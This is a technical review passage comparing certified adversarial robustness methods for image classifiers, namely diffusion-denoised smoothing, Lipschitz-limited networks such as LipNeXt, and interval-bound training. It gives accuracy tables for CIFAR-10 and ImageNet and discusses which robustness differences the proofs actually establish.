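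Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used existing diffusion models to denoise images before passing them to existing classifiers. This required no further training for ImageNet, and fine-tuning was optional for CIFAR-10. They ran only one denoising step, which was faster than the usual long sequence and gave more accurate classifications. The table shows certified accuracy at several l2 budgets. "Best earlier" is the highest score at each budget among the older methods they listed.

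| Dataset | Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cohen and colleagues | 61.0% | 43.0% | 22.0% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Best earlier | 74.9% | 63.4% | 39.8% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% | – | – |
| ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues | – | 49.0% | 37.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| ImageNet | Best earlier | – | 57.0% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
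| ImageNet | Carlini and colleagues | – | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The denoiser accounts for only part of the 14-point gain on ImageNet at a budget of 0.5. The classifier was a transformer with 305 million weights, the denoiser had another 552 million, and Carlini and colleagues marked their method, but none of the earlier ImageNet methods, as using extra data. Extra data alone raised one older method's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5 from 57.6% to 63.4%.

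In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the denoiser in this approach slightly misjudges the noise, so the classifier receives pictures unlike those it trained on. They searched for the noise that caused the worst mistakes and trained the classifier on the resulting pictures. They report the best certified accuracies to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

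Smoothing takes a lot of computation. To certify one CIFAR-10 image, Carlini and colleagues processed 100,000 noisy copies of it, which took about two minutes on one graphics chip at 825 images a second. On ImageNet they used 10,000 copies per image and tested only 1,000 images.

### Certified and attack-tested scores

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the best recent results for Lipschitz-limited networks. Their largest network has 2 billion weights and replaces convolutions with an operation that shifts some values to neighbouring positions, which preserves lengths exactly.

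The table compares leading certified scores with scores measured under attack. "Without sampling" covers interval training and Lipschitz-limited networks, whose proofs have no chance of error. A dash means the studies give no directly comparable figure for that budget.

| Dataset | Budget | Certified, without sampling | Certified, smoothing | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 35.4% | 14.6% | 73.71% |
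| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | 81.7% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | – | 65.5% | 84.86% |
| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | 41.2% | – | – |
| ImageNet | l2, 1 | 22.4% | 54.3% | – |
| ImageNet | l2, 2 | – | 30.4% | 56.30% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | – | – | 62.3% |

Some of the certified records are probably higher by now. Hedayatnia's team claims better smoothing results than those in the table, and the comparison by Mao and colleagues left out l-infinity-distance networks. The attack-tested figures for l2 on CIFAR-10 and for both norms on ImageNet come from networks described earlier, which Wang and Pang's group, Singh's group and others trained.

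The budgets differ more in severity than in numerical size. An l2 budget of 36/255 lets an attacker change one pixel value by 36 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by only two thirds of a step each. On this easy test, the certified 81.7% is close to the 84.86% that the best attack-tested network kept at a budget about three and a half times as large.

Converting between norms explains the empty cells in the last row. An l-infinity change of 4/255 to an ImageNet picture of the usual size can have an l2 length of up to 6.1, so a smoothing certificate would need a radius of 6.1 to cover every such change. At half that radius, the best certified accuracy had already fallen to 23.4%.

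For CIFAR-10, converting l2 certificates to l-infinity sometimes favours smoothing. An l-infinity change of 2/255 has an l2 length of at most 0.43, so the 65.5% that Carlini and colleagues certified at an l2 budget of 0.5 also holds for an l-infinity budget of 2/255. This is slightly above the 64.41% from MTL-IBP. Mao and colleagues concluded that methods without randomness dominate under l-infinity. They are clearly right at 8/255, but at 2/255 they compared their results with a smoothing method that reached only 51.98%. Comparing MTL-IBP with Carlini's classifier is not quite fair to MTL-IBP either, because Carlini's classifier was pre-trained on a much larger set of photographs and its certificates have a small chance of error.

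### How much the architecture matters

Most of the differences in published results between types of layer in Lipschitz-limited networks disappear when the networks are closer in size and all train on extra generated images. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l2 budget of 36/255 for five ways of building orthogonal or nearly orthogonal layers. Hu and colleagues collected the figures, many of them from work by Lai and colleagues.

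| Layer type | Earlier networks, original data | Similar sizes, generated images added |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 61.4% | 77.7% |
| SOC | 62.6% | 78.2% |
| LOT | 64.3% | 76.4% |
| SLL | 64.8% | 76.8% |
| BRO | 70.6% | 78.3% |

The networks in the middle column had 18 million to 236 million weights, and their certified accuracies spanned 9.2 points. Those in the last column had 59 million to 83 million weights and spanned 1.9 points. Cayley layers also moved from last place to third.

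Extra data had a larger effect than the choice of layer. Adding generated images to the training data of one LipNeXt network with 256 million weights raised its certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255, and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. In a separate study cited by Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

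Hu and colleagues also changed one part of their network at a time, using only the original CIFAR-10 images. Replacing the activation function or the way the network handled the picture's edges changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by about a point at most. Removing the shift operation had by far the largest effect, lowering certified accuracy from 73.2% to 53.6%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could no longer combine information from different parts of the picture. The two fell in proportion, so 86% of the correctly classified images had a certificate with or without the shift.

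Network size mattered more on ImageNet. In tests on 400 of its classes at an l2 budget of 1, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing depth from 8 layers to 128 at a fixed width raised it from 22.4% to 26.8%. Five networks with 1 billion weights each, but different widths and depths, scored between 28.6% and 30.0%.

The ranking of designs can also depend on the budget. Without generated images in training, Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal network certified 64.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255, 9 points less than the 256-million-weight LipNeXt. At 108/255, it certified 49.0%, almost 6 points more than LipNeXt. The change in ranking may come from the training loss rather than the layers, since a loss that rewards larger margins also improves certified accuracy at large budgets and lowers clean accuracy.

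### Which differences the proofs establish

A higher certified score alone does not show that a network is more robust, because the other network's proof may be looser. A network's true robust accuracy on a set of test images is certain to be higher than another's only when its certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack at the same budget.

Training method alone can produce a provable difference in robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the MTL-IBP network had a certified accuracy of 64.41%, while the network trained with plain interval bounds had 56.10% accuracy under attack. The two networks share an architecture and a dataset, so the training method accounts for a gap of at least 8.3 points, which no future attack can reverse.

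A network's robust accuracy can never exceed its clean accuracy, so clean accuracy can replace an attack as the upper bound when comparing architectures. The full LipNeXt network had a certified accuracy of 73.2%, while a version without the shift operation classified 62.2% of clean images correctly. The full design is therefore at least 11 points more robust at that budget. This difference between two architectures is proved, but one of them was deliberately weakened by removing the shift operation.

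Comparisons between more competitive designs are rarely so clear. The 256-million-weight LipNeXt also passes the test against Prach and Lampert's network at 36/255, where its certified accuracy of 73.2% is above that network's clean accuracy of 71.6%, but the two teams trained their networks differently. At 108/255, Prach and Lampert's network has the higher certified accuracy, but LipNeXt's 43.3% is only a lower limit, so its real robust accuracy could be above or below that of the other network.
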